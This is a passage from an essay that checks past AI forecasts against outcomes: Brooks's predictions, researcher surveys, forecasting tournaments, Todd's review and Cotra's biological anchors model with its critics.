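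| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Right: under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | Almost certainly right: no solid demonstration of even one task |
| A conversational program that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily become repetitive | Laboratory version not before 2023, in use by 2025 | About right |
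| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023–2027 | Doubtful |

Most of these are "no earlier than" forecasts, which are wrong only if the event happens before the date given. The electric-car prediction will be right whether sales reach 30% in 2027 or in 2060. Someone who predicted "not before 2100" for everything would also have a good record by now, so Brooks's successes show that he was right to reject the hype of 2018, but not that his dates are accurate. He admits that his date for the robot for elderly people was off, and now thinks it is much further away than 2028.

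Whether Brooks's taxi forecast for 2032 was too late depends on what counts as driverless. Waymo, a sister company of Google, already carries passengers in cars without drivers. Brooks objects that remote staff give the cars instructions when they get stuck, and that Waymo pays gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open. He has a point, since many Waymo cars blocked junctions during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 while they waited for a person to confirm that they could pass a dead traffic light. But Brooks accepted Waymo's service as driverless when he marked his prediction about 50 cities, and he should use the same definition for both. His forecast would also fail the rule Armstrong applied to Kurzweil, that a prediction counts only if someone who believed it could have profited. An investor who trusted Brooks in 2018 would have expected no such service for 14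 years.

Brooks counts language models as the "next big thing" and says he was lucky with the date. In 2018 he had no idea that it would be language models, although the key paper had appeared six months before. Language models are a form of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, so they hardly lie beyond it. His record is therefore roughly the reverse of Kurzweil's. Brooks's caution worked for machines that act in the physical world, where Kurzweil's forecasts were too early, but he was less reliable about software.

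### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Surveys show whether other researchers were as cautious as Brooks. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 AI researchers and repeated nearly all the questions from surveys in 2016 and 2022. Separate questions covered when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when the same would be true of every occupation. The table gives the years by which the researchers' combined forecasts put the chance of each at 50%.

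| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. It was reasonable for researchers to change their minds after seeing these systems, but their earlier answers had shown no sign of such a change.

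The dates in the two columns are also inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2023 dates are 69 years apart, five times the jump between surveys. Many researchers clearly had no settled view, and their answers depended on the wording.

The headline dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each researcher's answers and then merge the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 95%, 30% and 25%. The average is 50%, so averaging would give 2050 as the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The median is only 30%, so using the median would give a later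 year.

Researchers' forecasts for smaller milestones were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, which was too early. Their forecast for mathematics was much too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

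### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments offer a fairer test, because the questions have fixed end dates and people can be wrong in either direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity and related technologies, including experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political events. In September 2025 the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the answers to the 38 of 172 questions that were known by then. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

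| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters more so. But the four mistakes were hardly independent, because anyone who failed to expect the rapid progress in language models would have made all of them.

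The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. So they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

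Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend continues. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did no better than extending the trend. Moravec had also relied on trends, so this result gives some support to his approach for quantities that can be measured every year. Superforecasters may have done badly on AI because they are used to forecasting politics, where expecting little change usually works.

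Open Philanthropy found similarly mixed results in a prize tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, but overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, though to a lesser extent.

People can also forecast benchmarks well over short periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI called the 60% forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, fairly close, but later corrected the actual score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error to about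 13 points. The forecasts that missed were mostly too low.

### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

In October 2026, Todd checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

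| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

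The third row measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Todd's forecasts of the two test scores were too low, although he was more optimistic than most of his fellow panelists. His FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the 40% that Epoch AI's forecasters had correctly expected for the end of 2025.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure it would stay fast, so he chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of progress at low scores as adding points rather than multiplying the score. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress will take it from 10% to 20%, but he had been thinking of a rise from 10% to 12%. Shannon described this straight-line error in 1963.

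Todd may prove too optimistic in expecting the leading AI companies to earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. His comparison also covers a period of unusually fast progress, which favored the boldest forecasters, who would have looked reckless in a slow period.

Superforecasters have since become bolder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups expected AI to manage only three- to four-hour tasks by the end of 2026.

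### Why biological anchors pointed to the 2050s

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report carefully extends Moravec's method to training a mind instead of running one. She estimated how much computing training would take from several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Most started from the human brain, with different assumptions about how long a task the machine must learn to plan. The most demanding anchor was the computing needed to repeat evolution.

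She then forecast how fast "effective computing" would grow. This is the product of how much companies spend, how much computing a dollar buys, and how efficiently the training methods use it. Her median date, 2052, is when the supply reaches the weighted average of the anchors.

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks Cotra was right that more computing would drive progress and nearly right about spending and prices, but about twenty years too late. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and Alexander puts the distance still to cover at about twelve factors of ten. If effective computing grows *g*-fold each year, the wait from 2020 is roughly

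12 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years.

Alexander, drawing on a 2025 report card by John Crox, writes that Cotra expected effective computing to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her largest error was assuming that training methods would become 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI's data show a yearly improvement of 200%, which means efficiency tripled.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Yearly growth in effective computing | Wait from 2020 | Date |
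|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, as Cotra assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 years | 2042 |
| 1.7-fold, as in her main source | 4.7-fold | 18 years | 2038 |
| 3-fold, as Epoch AI measured | 8.3-fold | 13 years | 2033 |
| 3-fold, with measured growth in computing as well | 10.7-fold | 12 years | 2032 |

The first date is earlier than Cotra's 2052 because her full model lets spending growth slow down and gives some weight to much harder anchors. The difference between the rows is what matters here, and most of it comes from efficiency. Crox put the measured numbers into a 2023 update of Cotra's model and got a date of 2030.

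Cotra's caution caused part of the error. Her main source had found that matching AlexNet in 2019 took 1/44 of the computing it took in 2012, which meant efficiency had grown 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress would be slower on a broad, difficult goal than on a narrow test that researchers were trying to beat. Later research suggested that efficiency instead improves slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and much faster on hard ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

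### What critics made of the method

Some critics had seen the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that such a complicated model could depend on one or two numbers, such as training efficiency, which Cotra had hardly researched. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, objected that she had used single values for important quantities instead of ranges. According to Astral Codex Ten, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Her range was too narrow even though her date was cautious, unlike McCarthy's range, which had been too wide to be useful.

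Another objection is to Cotra's starting point, her estimate that the training methods of 2020 were about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between other machines and living things, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a reader's remark that most of these comparisons would have given the same answer twenty years earlier or later. By Cotra's own rate, training methods become 190 times more efficient in twenty years, so the same estimate can't be right for both 2000 and 2020.

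Yudkowsky didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such change has happened, because developers have kept scaling up the same basic method. The main new development was letting models reason longer before answering, which he thinks is too small a change to count. Other readers think it is the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind.

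Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, whatever the method. Either deep learning would work quickly, or, if it was going to take until the 2050s, many people would look for something faster and probably find it. Alexander accepts this reasoning and thinks deep learning turned out to be the quick route. But nobody can yet check Cotra's date. The 2050s look too late because growth has been faster than she assumed, and that conclusion still depends on her estimate of how much computing human-level AI needs.

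### What short-range results can tell us about thirty-year forecasts

Cotra's formula calculates the wait for human-level AI from the distance to it and the speed of progress. Tournaments and benchmarks measure the speed but reveal little about the distance, because nobody knows which test scores amount to human-level AI. At the measured growth rate, a distance of twelve factors of ten takes 12 years, and a distance of twenty would take 19. Growth could also slow down, since companies can't increase their spending several-fold every year for decades.

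A forecast that something will happen in 2054 can turn out too late in any year before then, but nobody can show it was too early until 2054 has passed. People who check recent long-range forecasts today will therefore find mostly errors of excessive caution. The tournament results are better evidence because their deadlines have passed, but those deadlines were only a few years after the forecasts were made.

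The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The test is weak because the groups hardly differed in accuracy and few of the questions were about AI.

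A more relevant question from the same tournament is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that human-level AI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
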